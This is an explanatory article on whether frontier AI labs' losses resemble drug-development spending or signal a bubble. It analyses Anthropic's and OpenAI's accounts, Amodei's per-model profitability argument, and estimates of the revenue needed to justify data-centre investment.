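# AI lab spending, drug development and the question of a bubble

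## How drug companies and AI labs spend before they earn

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The two best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both have grown very fast but reported losses in the billions of dollars, because they pay for research, staff and computing power before their models bring in money. Critics take the losses as a sign of a bubble. Defenders answer that research always costs money before it earns any, and some, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, point to drug companies, which may spend ten years or more developing a drug before its first sale.

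An AI lab loses billions of dollars while it grows. Whether that is a bubble or research that has yet to make money depends first on what people mean by "bubble", and then on which loss they have in mind and whose it is.

### What a bubble claim asserts

A bubble is a period in which prices or investment are well above what later earnings can justify, and then fall. Investors may pay too much for shares, or companies may build too much, such as more data centres than customers will pay to use. Either can happen alone, though high share prices make it easier to raise money for building.

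Both versions are claims about future earnings. Anthropic priced its first public share sale at $83 a share on November 18, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. If investors eventually settle on paying 25 times yearly profit, a plausible multiple for a large established business, that valuation corresponds to a profit of $60 billion a year, or more if buyers want a return for the years of waiting. Anyone who calls the price a bubble is predicting that profits on this scale will come too late or not at all. Anthropic's latest quarterly operating loss, $567 million, is less than 0.05% of the valuation and matters here only as far as it helps to forecast those profits.

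A loss during the building phase does not by itself show whether a project is sound, because companies with hopeless projects lose money then too. Profits do not rule out a bubble either. Cisco, which sold equipment that carried internet traffic, was solidly profitable when its shares peaked in March 2000, and they went on to lose more than four-fifths of their value. Its customers were real, but investors had paid too much for the growth they expected.

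### From a molecule to a medicine

A drug usually begins with an idea about a disease, such as that a certain protein's activity makes it worse. Chemists and biologists search for a molecule that changes that activity, then alter the molecule until it is potent and stable enough to test. The company gives it to animals, mainly to look for toxic effects, and then asks the regulator for permission to test it in people. Discovery and animal testing together often take three to six years.

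Human testing has three phases. In Phase 1, the company gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to learn what dose they can tolerate. This takes from several months to about a year. In Phase 2, doctors give it to perhaps a few hundred patients and look for signs that it works, commonly for up to two years. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients and takes one to four years. The regulator then reviews the results, which in the United States takes about a year for an ordinary application. The whole process, including pauses between stages, tends to take ten to fifteen years, and most candidates that enter human trials never reach approval.

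Apart from narrow exceptions, a company may not sell a drug until the regulator approves it. A young biotech firm with a single candidate drug therefore has no sales for most or all of the time before approval. After approval, the company sells under exclusivity, the period in which patents or regulators keep copies off the market. A patent lasts twenty years from filing, but companies file early, so much of the term has passed by the first sale.

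### From an experiment to a paid model

A lab's work also begins with research. Its staff test changes to a model's design, training data or training method on small models, and keep the changes that still help as the models get larger. This research is ongoing, and it can use more compute (the processing capacity labs use to train models and run them for customers) than the final training run.

In the main run, the model spends weeks to a few months learning to predict text from an enormous body of writing and code. The lab then trains the model further by rewarding it for good answers and completed tasks, before testing and releasing it. A lab can often get from the start of the main run to release in well under a year.

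Customers start paying for a model on the day of its release, through subscriptions or by the amount of text they send and receive. Usage-based sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). A pill costs little to make once a company has approval to sell it, but a model uses computing capacity for every answer. A lab's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) is therefore an open question in a way it seldom is for a new drug. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same half-year, nearly three times what it spent on staff.

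Accounts of lab finances are often organized by model generation, meaning one model or family of models, the research that produced it and the revenue it earns until it is replaced. A lab normally sells one generation while it trains the next. Replacement also pushes prices down. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that price cuts on new model versions and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million.

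A lab's revenue depends on its rivals' models as much as its own. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in that third quarter, after 144% in the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown partly to model quality, writing that people had disliked three versions of Anthropic's Opus model while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. This is one observer's reading, and he also mentions claims that use is seasonally weak in summer. But it is at least plausible, because customers who pay by use can leave without breaking a contract.

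### Reading the accounts

Accountants treat research differently from building, and much of the argument about losses depends on this difference. Under US rules, a company deducts research and development spending (R&D expense) from profit in the year it spends the money. It deducts capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, over several years as depreciation.

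Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion this year, one on research and the other on servers it expects to use for five years. The first company's profit falls by $10 billion this year, while the second's falls by $2 billion a year for five years. Research spending reduces profit immediately, so a biotech company whose trials are going well will often report bigger losses each year, because later trials are larger. For the same reason, heavy spending leads to a reported loss sooner at an AI lab that does research on rented machines than at the cloud company that owns them.

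Newspapers quote at least three figures as a company's profit or loss, and for a frontier lab these can differ greatly. The table gives the figures Franzen took from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public.

| Measure | What it counts | Anthropic, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales to customers in the period | $16.3 billion |
| Operating result | Revenue minus the costs of running the business, research included | Loss of $693 million |
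| Net result | The operating result after interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments | Loss of $80.7 billion |
| Operating cash flow | Cash received from customers minus cash paid to staff and suppliers | Inflow of $3.93 billion |

The net loss is more than a hundred times the operating loss, mainly because of how convertible notes are accounted for. Anthropic had raised money partly through these notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. When the shares become more valuable, so does the lender's right to them, and the company must count the increase as a loss although it pays nothing out. About $72.4 billion of the half-year's net loss came from revaluing such instruments. The investor records a corresponding gain. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis, cites a $12.3 billion increase that Amazon reported in a single quarter,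 mainly from its Anthropic stock. Because the net loss grew when investors valued the company more highly, it is close to useless as a measure of what Anthropic spent ahead of its earnings.

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 have the same gap between operating loss and net loss, and a much larger operating loss. Cape Fear Advisors put the company's revenue at $13.07 billion, its operating loss at $20.92 billion and its net loss at $60.4 billion. Roughly $40 billion of the net loss again comes from revaluing financial instruments. The $20.92 billion operating loss is a real shortfall between sales and costs, and anyone defending lab losses has to explain it.

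Operating cash flow also needs careful interpretation. Anthropic attributed part of its $3.93 billion inflow to timing, since customers had paid and some of its own bills were not yet due. The measure also excludes capital expenditure, so a company can have a healthy operating cash flow while spending more than that on buildings and machines.

Even the operating result mixes different kinds of cost. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company attributed the loss to buying $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching charitable donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating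 profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter. Over the nine months to September, its operating loss was $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, or about 4%. It is fair to say that OpenAI was losing billions in 2025, but the phrase fits Anthropic in 2026 rather loosely.

Revenue is also ambiguous when given as a run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Run rate is not a standard accounting measure, and companies define it differently, as Smalera (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1*. When a company is growing quickly, its run rate is far higher than any annual revenue it has reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gave Anthropic's run rate as $4 billion in July 2025 and more than $9 billion by January 2026. Its reported revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports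 $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

By May 2026 Anthropic's run rate had reached $47 billion, according to Fortune (2026). That implies about $3.9 billion a month, and the second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion in the later filing averages just under that. So the figure fairly reflected May's revenue, but it was a poor guide to a year's income. Customers who pay by use don't have to keep buying at May's pace, and Anthropic warned investors that its revenue might not keep growing.

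### Labs, cloud companies and start-ups

People who argue about "AI spending" often mean different spenders. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models, and outsiders can study how their customers behave. They spend on research, staff and mostly rented compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Google build data centres and rent out the capacity, though Google belongs in both groups because it also trains its own frontier models. Their spending is mainly capital expenditure, and they pay for much of it with profits from older businesses. If they have built too much, the cost will show up later, as depreciation on machines that too few customers want or as a sudden write-down.

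Some AI start-ups raise money with no product on sale. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars this way. Such companies most resemble young biotech firms, because investors can judge them only by their research and researchers.

Comparisons between AI and drug development concern either the labs or the start-ups that have no product. Most estimates of a bubble are instead based on how much revenue would be needed to pay for the cloud companies' data centres. A good defence of research losses may therefore not answer the case against the data centres, and vice versa.

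The risks differ as well. In Chicago Booth Review's *Is A.I. Startup Funding a Rerun of the Dot-Com Bubble?* (2023), a panel discussion, the investor Stefan Hepp separated technology risk from the risk of finding no customers. A company that builds rockets does not know whether they will fly, but satellite owners are waiting if they do. Facebook had almost nothing to invent, but nobody knew whether anyone beyond a few students would want it. A new drug is more like the rocket, since patients with the disease already exist. A start-up that promises a far more capable model is probably like the rocket too. A data centre is more like Facebook, because engineers know how to build one but not who will rent it or at what price.

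Labs that already sell models face both risks, and competition makes the two hard to separate. Max Rumpf, who ran an AI start-up and sat on the same panel, said that products built on language models could become outdated within about a month, because a rival who started later could use a better model. Hepp replied that he would avoid that kind of technology risk because he could not protect the investment. They were speaking in 2023 about small companies, at a time when early funding rounds valued a start-up at about $90 million on average.

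The boundary between labs and cloud companies has also become less clear since then. Anthropic is setting up its own dedicated infrastructure, which it calls Anthropic Direct, and one equipment lease will cost it about $125.2 billion in rent over five years. It has also signed many compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years, often whether or not it uses the capacity. Rijo put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion over about two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic owes about $121.3 billion of that to Google's cloud business, and Google expects it as revenue.

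The total is about thirteen times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic will record it as an expense only as the capacity comes into use, so hardly any of it appears in the company's operating result so far.

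## The case that lab losses are ordinary research spending

Commitments on that scale pay off only if Anthropic's models earn more than they cost. In 2025 John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked Dario Amodei on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* how a business works when it pays for training up front and then owns a model that quickly loses value. Amodei argued that each of a lab's models can earn more than it costs while the lab itself loses more every year.

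### One company for each model

Amodei answered with a hypothetical example in round numbers. A lab trains a model for $100 million in 2023. In 2024 the model goes on sale and brings in $200 million, while the lab trains a successor for $1 billion. The successor brings in $2 billion in 2025, and the lab spends $10 billion on a third model.

| Year | Income from the previous model | Spending on the next model | Reported result |
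|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $100 million | Loss of $100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | Loss of $800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | Loss of $8 billion |

The models trained in 2023 and 2024 each earned twice what they cost, and the third has not gone on sale yet, but the yearly accounts make the business look as if it is getting worse fast. Amodei suggested thinking of each model as a company. The lab collects income from one while it founds another that needs far more money up front. Venture investors expect a start-up to spend first and earn later, and in his view a frontier lab repeats that cycle with each model.

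The example works only if a model that costs ten times as much also earns ten times as much. Amodei expected this because he thought customers would pay much more for a more capable model. He said that if the extra spending takes a model from the level of a smart undergraduate to that of a smart PhD student, a pharmaceutical company will often say the better model is worth about ten times more. He also pointed to Anthropic's sales, which went from nothing at the start of 2023 to $100 million that year and $1 billion the next. Those figures show revenue growing tenfold but don't include what the models cost.

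The comparison with drugs came up almost in passing. Collison observed that models arrive in separate generations, whereas a cloud company adds data centres steadily, and mentioned engine manufacturers. Amodei suggested fighter jets and then drug development. He said a lab is almost like a drug company, where "you develop one drug, and then if that works, you develop 10 drugs", and then 100 if those work. "The drug development market does not work like that numerically," he added immediately, "but it is as if it did."

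Amodei was comparing the pattern of spending, in which a company pays for separate projects in advance and success leads to a larger batch. He did not mention the ten-year wait for a drug's first sale, which other people often have in mind when they repeat the comparison. The lab in his example also takes a bigger gamble than the drug company, which finds out whether one drug works before it starts ten. The lab trains the $1 billion model in the same year that the $100 million model is earning its revenue, so it commits the larger sum before it knows how the smaller model turned out.

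Amodei described two ways the growth could end. If models reached a size that nobody could exceed, a lab would no longer have to pay for ever larger successors and would become a big and very profitable business. If models stopped improving, the lab would have spent a great deal on a model that earned nothing extra, and the business would return to its earlier size. He said the only relevant questions were how large the industry would be when it settled down and whether it would overshoot first.

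An overshoot could be very costly by his own numbers. The models trained in 2023 and 2024 made a combined profit of $1.1 billion, and the lab would lose about nine times that if the $10 billion model turned out no better than its predecessor. If a lab keeps doubling its money on each model and spending ten times as much on the next, its past profits will always total about a ninth of the newest model's cost, so even a long run of profitable models would offset little of the loss from one that failed.

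Amodei had an interest in the conclusion, as a founder of a company that was relying on investors to cover its losses. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, warned that chief executives can be expected to give an optimistic account, and estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 did not earn back its development cost. Amodei also gave no actual figures. When Collison suggested that models were paying for themselves in nine to twelve months, Amodei declined to make "any specific claims" and said only that the business looked very viable model by model.

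### When a growing company reports a loss

The arithmetic in the example applies to any company that spends money before it earns a return. The general rule and the three cases that follow are this reference's own calculations.

Suppose a company spends C(t) on projects in year t, and its spending grows by a factor of g every year. Each year's spending returns m times that amount, all at once, L years later. In Amodei's example, g is 10, m is 2 and L is 1.

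This year's income comes from the projects of L years ago, so the year's result is

result = m × C(t − L) − C(t)

Spending has grown by a factor of g in each of the L years since then, which means that C(t − L) is C(t) divided by g^L. Substituting this gives

result = C(t) × (m / g^L − 1)

The company reports a loss exactly when g^L is greater than m, which is the same as saying that g is greater than m^(1/L).

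The last expression is the project's rate of return, or how fast the money put into it grows each year. Someone who puts in $1 and gets back $2.59 ten years later has earned 10% a year, because 1.10 to the tenth power is about 2.59. A company of this kind therefore reports a loss when its spending grows faster than its projects' rate of return, and a profit when its spending grows more slowly.

The table applies the rule to Amodei's lab, to a drug maker with a modest return, and to a lab whose models lose money.

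| | Amodei's lab | Drug maker | Bad lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the money (L) | 1 year | 10 years | 1 year |
| Money back for each dollar spent (m) | $2.00 | $2.59 | $0.80 |
| Yearly growth in spending (g) | Tenfold | 1.12-fold | Threefold |
| Rate of return | 100% a year | 10% a year | −20% a year |
| Result per dollar spent, while spending grows | Loss of 80 cents | Loss of 17 cents | Loss of 73 cents |
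| Result per dollar spent, after spending levels off | Profit of $1.00 | Profit of $1.59 | Loss of 20 cents |

All three companies report losses that grow every year. Amodei's lab loses more per dollar than the bad lab, so an investor who compared the two by their losses would choose the lab whose models are unprofitable.

The difference appears only when spending levels off, meaning that the company spends the same amount on new projects each year. Amodei's lab then becomes profitable within a year. The drug maker becomes profitable in the second year but takes ten years to reach the full $1.59, because until then its income still comes from older, smaller batches of projects. The bad lab keeps losing money until it stops making models.

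The drug maker could earn money after growth stops and still be a bad investment, because its return also has to match the cost of capital, the yearly return that investors require. If investors could get 11% elsewhere at the same risk, a company returning 10% a year would be a poor choice even with $1.59 of profit on each dollar.

The rule also limits how far the comparison with drug companies can justify lab losses. A drug maker with a 10% annual return reports a loss when its spending grows by more than 10% a year, which is not unusual for an expanding company. A lab that doubles its money in a year reports a loss only if it more than doubles its spending every year. Such a lab can't attribute its losses to a long wait for returns, as a drug company can.

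Outside investors have to pay for that growth. If Amodei's example continued, the lab would lose $80 billion in 2026 and $800 billion in 2027. The 2026 essay *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* guesses that OpenAI or Anthropic could perhaps raise another $250 billion to $500 billion, but very probably not $1 trillion. By that guess, a lab growing at this pace would run out of money within a couple of years, even if every model it sold was a success.

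### Serving costs and the real figures

The rule assumes that all of a model's income arrives on one date, while a lab actually collects it month by month until it replaces the model. This simplification matters little, because income that arrives over time still has a rate of return, and a company whose spending always grows faster than that rate still reports a loss. A bigger problem is that m is unlikely to stay fixed while spending rises tenfold. It is also unclear which costs belong to which model, since a lab's experiments may help several models or none.

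The most important omission is the cost of serving customers, which Amodei mentioned to Collison but left out of what he called a cartoonish example. Published estimates suggest that including it can reverse the result. Using figures reported by The Information, the research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers, which leaves a gross margin of 40%. It estimates that Anthropic spent another $4.1 billion on training.

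At a 40% margin, a model that costs $1 billion to train and brings in $2 billion leaves $800 million after serving costs. That makes m 0.8 instead of 2, so the lab in Amodei's example becomes the bad lab. To break even at this margin, a model has to bring in 2.5 times its training cost.

Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the data company PitchBook that Anthropic's margin was −94% in 2024. If that is a gross margin, Anthropic spent $1.94 on serving for every dollar it took in, so revenue from its models as a group could not have covered their training that year. But the margin improved rapidly, from −94% to 40% in a year, and m rises with the margin.

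The 2025 figures don't show whether Anthropic's models were paying for themselves by then. They imply about $1.8 billion left after serving costs. If the return on training spending comes a year later, as in the example, the models paid for themselves only if Anthropic spent less than $1.8 billion on training in 2024.

### How Amodei restated the argument in 2026

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asked Amodei how frontier labs would ever make a profit. Amodei answered with an example that this time included serving costs. A model costs $1 billion to train, and the next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, for a profit of $2 billion. Meanwhile the lab spends $10 billion on the next model, so he said the company loses money even though each model is profitable.

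In the growth rule, m is now 3, because $3 billion is left after serving costs for each $1 billion of training. A lab like this breaks even if its spending triples every year and reports a loss if its spending grows faster. Amodei said that compute across the industry was growing about threefold a year. The tenfold step in his example probably overstates the current pace, because according to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, including both training and serving, rose about 4.3-fold from the first nine months of 2025 to the same months of 2026.

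He again said the numbers were stylized and that he did not want to give information about Anthropic. So the 75% gross margin in this version is an assumption, well above the 40% reported for 2025.

Amodei gave Patel a second explanation for losses, which he had not given Collison. Suppose a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half for training and half for serving customers. The serving half supports $150 billion of revenue, so the lab makes a $50 billion profit. But the lab has to reserve the compute a year or two ahead, and customer demand then determines how much of it goes to serving them.

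On these numbers, the lab breaks even when customers use a third of the compute. If they use only $30 billion worth, revenue is $90 billion and the lab loses $10 billion, but its researchers get $70 billion worth of compute. If customers use $70 billion worth, the lab makes $110 billion and its researchers get only $30 billion worth. Amodei, who called the forecasting problem "hellish", concluded that a lab makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it.

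In the 2025 version, a lab loses money because it has chosen to start a bigger project. In the second explanation, it loses money because it bought capacity for customers who never came, and its researchers use the surplus. The accounts would show high research spending in both cases, so an outsider could not easily tell which had happened.

Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was roughly $10 billion, annualized, at the start of 2026. Continued growth at that rate would take it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of compute on that assumption and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Reaching the forecast a year late would be enough, he said. He said that Anthropic had therefore bought less compute, and that some rivals seemed not to have worked through the risk, though as a competitor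 he has an interest in believing that.

Anthropic's results since then only partly fit the second explanation. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, noted that the company's first operating profit came when revenue soared. But in the next quarter, expensive compute bought at short notice helped push it back into a loss. Amodei's model leaves out the possibility that a lab that reserves too little compute will have to pay much more for it later instead of making a profit.

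### The same argument from OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made similar claims at a dinner with reporters in August 2025. He said that OpenAI was profitable on inference, meaning running models for customers, and added, "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company" (Willison 2025).

This is a weaker claim than Amodei's, because a company that covers its serving costs may still never recover what it spends on training. The bad lab in the table above could truthfully make the same claim. It gets back 80 cents on each dollar it spent the year before, but it would keep all of that money if it trained nothing new.

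Altman made a stronger claim that December in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz (2025), *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Explains OpenAI's Bet On Profitability*, he said that OpenAI would be profitable "way, way earlier" if its training costs were not growing so much. Like Amodei, he was blaming the growth of training costs, which the bad lab could not truthfully do. Kantrowitz had said that OpenAI was reportedly going to lose about $120 billion before turning a profit in 2028 or 2029, and that it had committed to spending $1.4 trillion against revenue of about $20 billion. Altman answered that serving customers would take up a growing share of OpenAI's computing until the income from it exceeded the cost of training.

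He also said that worry would be reasonable if OpenAI had a lot of compute it could not sell at a profit, but that the company had always been short of compute. This test is useful in principle, but Amodei's second explanation suggests it could be hard to apply. A lab with weak demand can give its spare machines to its researchers, so its machines may never sit idle.

### Whether a lab can stop growing

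Both executives say profit will come when training costs stop rising so fast. Patel doubted a lab could ever reach that point. He said training the next model is a large part of what a frontier lab does, and a lab that stopped would make a profit for about two months and then lose its margins because it would no longer have the best model.

Amodei agreed that labs have to keep training, but argued that the cost of each new model must eventually level off. In the table above, a company that has levelled off still pays for a new model every year. His first reason was that growth in compute is limited by the size of the economy. If the industry's compute tripled every year, it would go from perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts built in 2026 to about 300 in 2029, at a cost of trillions of dollars a year. Even with AI, he expects the economy to grow by only 10% to 20% a year, so compute can't keep tripling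 for long. His second reason was diminishing returns. A lab that used 70% of its compute for training instead of 50% would get a model only about 1.4 times as large, and might do better to spend the difference on serving customers or hiring engineers.

Patel also asked why competition wouldn't remove the profits. Amodei compared AI with cloud computing, where high entry costs leave room for only three or four large providers. In economic theory, a few rival firms can keep prices above cost, and he thinks AI models differ from each other more than cloud services do. He conceded that if AI systems learn to build new models by themselves, that ability could spread so widely that nobody keeps an advantage.

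I think the weakest link is the assumption that a lab can reduce g and keep m.

A lab that levels off while its rivals keep growing soon has an inferior model, and its income falls along with its spending. Leveling off works best if all the labs do it together, for instance because none of them can raise more money. Customers would then have no better model to switch to, and the labs could keep earning money from their existing models.

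Models that anyone can download and run complicate even that outcome. Philipp Dubach points out in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that Amodei's example works only if every model brings in twice its training cost and customers keep paying enough extra for each improvement to sustain that. If a free alternative matches a $10 billion model after six months, the lab can charge a premium for only those six months. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* puts the delay at six to twelve months, and its rough modelling, which the essay does not set out, suggests that labs are unlikely to earn back their rising training costs in that time. Amodei's reply about entry costs addresses new companies that want to build a frontier model from scratch, but not cheap copies that arrive a few months late. These copies would do the most damage to the newest generation, on which the lab has spent the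 most.

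## The case that AI spending is a bubble

Even if Amodei is right that every model pays for itself, the companies that own the data centres could still lose money. The most developed argument for a bubble starts with those companies. Its supporters estimate how much customers would have to pay for AI, and how soon, to cover the cost of the buildings and machines.

Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and the economist Ryan Cummings have argued since October 2025 that AI is in a financial bubble. They expect the technology to be valuable, but they think the returns will come too late for today's investors. Cummings told Tech Policy Press that nobody can say definitively whether a bubble exists, though he thought it "much more likely than not".

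### Working backwards from the spending

Analysts usually value a company by forecasting its revenue. *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) instead starts with the spending and calculates the revenue that would justify it.

They estimate that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have together invested about $1.2 trillion in AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion of revenue from it. The six companies are forecast to spend a total of $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030.

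The next step is to decide how long AI chips can bring in revenue. Technology companies generally expect five or six years, and value the chips at zero after that. Revenue that arrives in year eight would therefore come too late to help recover the cost of a chip bought today.

Bernstein and Cummings also had to compare money spent now with money that arrives years later, and they used two standards. For their lower figure, they discounted future revenue at each company's weighted average cost of capital, which combines the returns its lenders and shareholders require. A company that only just meets this standard breaks even. For the higher figure, they required AI to earn as much as the companies' existing businesses do.

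The six companies need between $2.4 trillion and $3.8 trillion of revenue over the next six years to justify the money they have already spent. Including forecast spending, they need between $13.1 trillion and $18.7 trillion over ten years. The lower of those two figures is roughly their combined revenue from all products over the past ten years.

The lower figure matters more in judging whether AI spending is a bubble. A company gains from any investment that returns more than its cost of capital, even one less profitable than Google's search advertising. Revenue of $14 trillion would disappoint shareholders who are used to higher returns, but it would not make the spending a mistake.

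### A simple version

A much simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on a data centre that opens immediately, earns the same amount every year for six years and is then worthless. The company's investors require a 10% annual return.

A payment of $23 billion one year from now is worth $20.9 billion today, because $20.9 billion would grow to $23 billion at 10%. The same payment six years from now is worth only $13 billion today. Six yearly payments of $23 billion are together worth $100 billion, so the data centre has to clear $23 billion a year. For a cost I, a required return r and a life of N years, the formula is

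yearly payment = I × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−N)

The company also has to pay for electricity, staff and repairs. If these costs take half of its revenue, it needs $46 billion of revenue a year, or $276 billion over the six years. The table shows how the yearly figure changes with the life of the equipment and the required return.

| Required return | Equipment lasts 3 years | 6 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
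| 5% | $73 billion | $39 billion | $26 billion |
| 10% | $80 billion | $46 billion | $33 billion |
| 15% | $88 billion | $53 billion | $40 billion |

The life of the equipment matters far more than the required return. Cutting the equipment's life from six years to three raises the amount the data centre needs each year by about three-quarters, while raising the required return from 10% to 15% adds about 15%. If the data centre stands idle for its first year, it needs $58 billion a year for the remaining five, instead of $46 billion a year for all six.

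The middle cell of the table, applied to $5.7 trillion of spending, gives about $2.6 trillion of revenue a year once everything is running, and $15.7 trillion in total. That is close to the middle of Bernstein and Cummings's range.

A good deal depends on how long a chip lasts, and estimates differ by a factor of two. Fortune (2026) reports that Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates thinks AI hardware loses its value in about three years. The economist Servaas Storm, who predicts that the bubble will burst, says two or three. Brightman counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, its running costs and the cost of capital. An obsolete chip in this sense can still earn more than its electricity costs, so its owner would sensibly keep it running. Three years is probably too short an estimate of how long a chip earns money, though it may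 be about right for how long it earns well.

### How far other estimates agree

In *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (October 2026), Bernstein and Cummings pointed to other analysts who had independently reached similar results. Callum Williams of *The Economist*, who had argued in July that AI revenues were growing fast but not fast enough, compiled the comparison. The estimates suggest that companies need $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year in added AI revenue by 2030, five to six times what they make now.

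This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because analysts who start from similar spending plans and chip lives will get similar answers. The simple calculation above also falls in that range, using only one spending forecast and three round assumptions. The estimates will all be wrong if the chips last ten years or the companies cancel half the projects.

The "five to six times" figure also depends on a generous count of present revenue. It implies that AI already brings in about $500 billion a year, while the two economists' September figures imply about $180 billion for the six companies. The research group Exponential View, which tried to avoid double counting, found annualized revenue of $175 billion, according to The AI Daily Brief. From that level, AI revenue has to grow 13- to 17-fold.

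Other analysts calculated their totals differently. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh modelled all the US data centres that companies are likely to finish by 2032 (*Financing the AI Buildout*, 2026). The consultancy Bain assumed a normal ratio of capital spending to revenue (described in Cooter, *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments*, 2026). David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia estimated how much one year's spending has to bring in (cited by interest.co.nz). JPMorgan's estimate is older and much lower (cited in The Economist, *Investors bet on AI boom*).

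| Estimate | Spending covered | Revenue needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh, October version | Nearly $9 trillion, 2025–2032 | $3.55 trillion a year | 10% return, half of revenue left after running costs, six-year equipment |
| Bain | $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 | $6 trillion a year | Capital spending is 25% of revenue |
| Cahn | About $750 billion in 2026 | $1.5 trillion over the equipment's life | Revenue of twice the spending |
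| JPMorgan | $5 trillion to 2030 | $650 billion a year | Not given |

Van Nieuwerburgh tested his assumptions. According to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026), the required revenue rises to $5.38 trillion if only a third of revenue is left after running costs, and to $5.7 trillion if equipment lasts three years. The second change adds 60%, less than in the simple version, because he shortens the life of only the computing equipment, which makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a data centre campus. The buildings and power supply last longer.

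Bain's estimate is the least reliable. Microsoft already spends about 35% of its revenue on capital projects, and using that ratio lowers Bain's figure from $6 trillion to $4.3 trillion. A year earlier, Bain had put the need at $2 trillion by 2030, according to *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*.

Cahn's figure is a minimum because it matches the simple version with a required return of zero. JPMorgan's figure is hard to defend for equipment that wears out, because even if all revenue were profit, $650 billion a year would take more than 15 years to recover $5 trillion with a 10% annual return.

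### Whether revenue could grow that fast

The best counterargument is how fast AI revenue is growing. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. If the two labs had to supply the whole $2.4 trillion by the end of 2030, they would have to roughly double their revenue every year, or grow about 19% every quarter. Anthropic grew 47% even in its slow third quarter of 2026.

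Anyone who calls the required revenue impossible has to explain why growth will fall so far below its present rate. There is good reason to expect some slowing, since You and Bye note that technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. Doubling revenue four times from $105 billion would be unprecedented, but the growth of the past two years was also unprecedented.

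The optimistic case is weaker in the near term. Bernstein and Cummings calculate that the six companies need to make $520 billion to $850 billion in the next year, three to four and a half times what they made this year. If they fall short, they will have to make more in later years. Bernstein and Cummings compare AI with electricity, which supplied 5% of mechanical power in 1900 and took another thirty years to reach 80%. Factories had to rearrange their floors before electric motors were worth much to them, and companies adopting AI may face a similar delay. A delay would be a bigger problem for AI because chips have a much shorter useful life than generators.

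A second reply is that cloud companies can't build fast enough to meet demand. S&P Global (2026) reported in March that demand for AI capacity continued to exceed supply, and that customers who ran AI on a cloud service also bought more of its ordinary services. This is evidence that existing capacity has customers, but much more is under construction. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that today's shortage "cannot establish what pricing will look like" after that capacity opens. Some of the demand also comes from labs that are spending their investors' money.

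The third reply depends on products that nobody has built yet. Bain expects existing consumer and business uses to be worth up to $1.8 trillion a year by 2031, which leaves $4.2 trillion to come from elsewhere. It suggests AI in search, self-driving vehicles and drones, robotics, and new products such as medicines. Any of these might be large, but a forecast that relies on new markets for more than two-thirds of its revenue is speculative.

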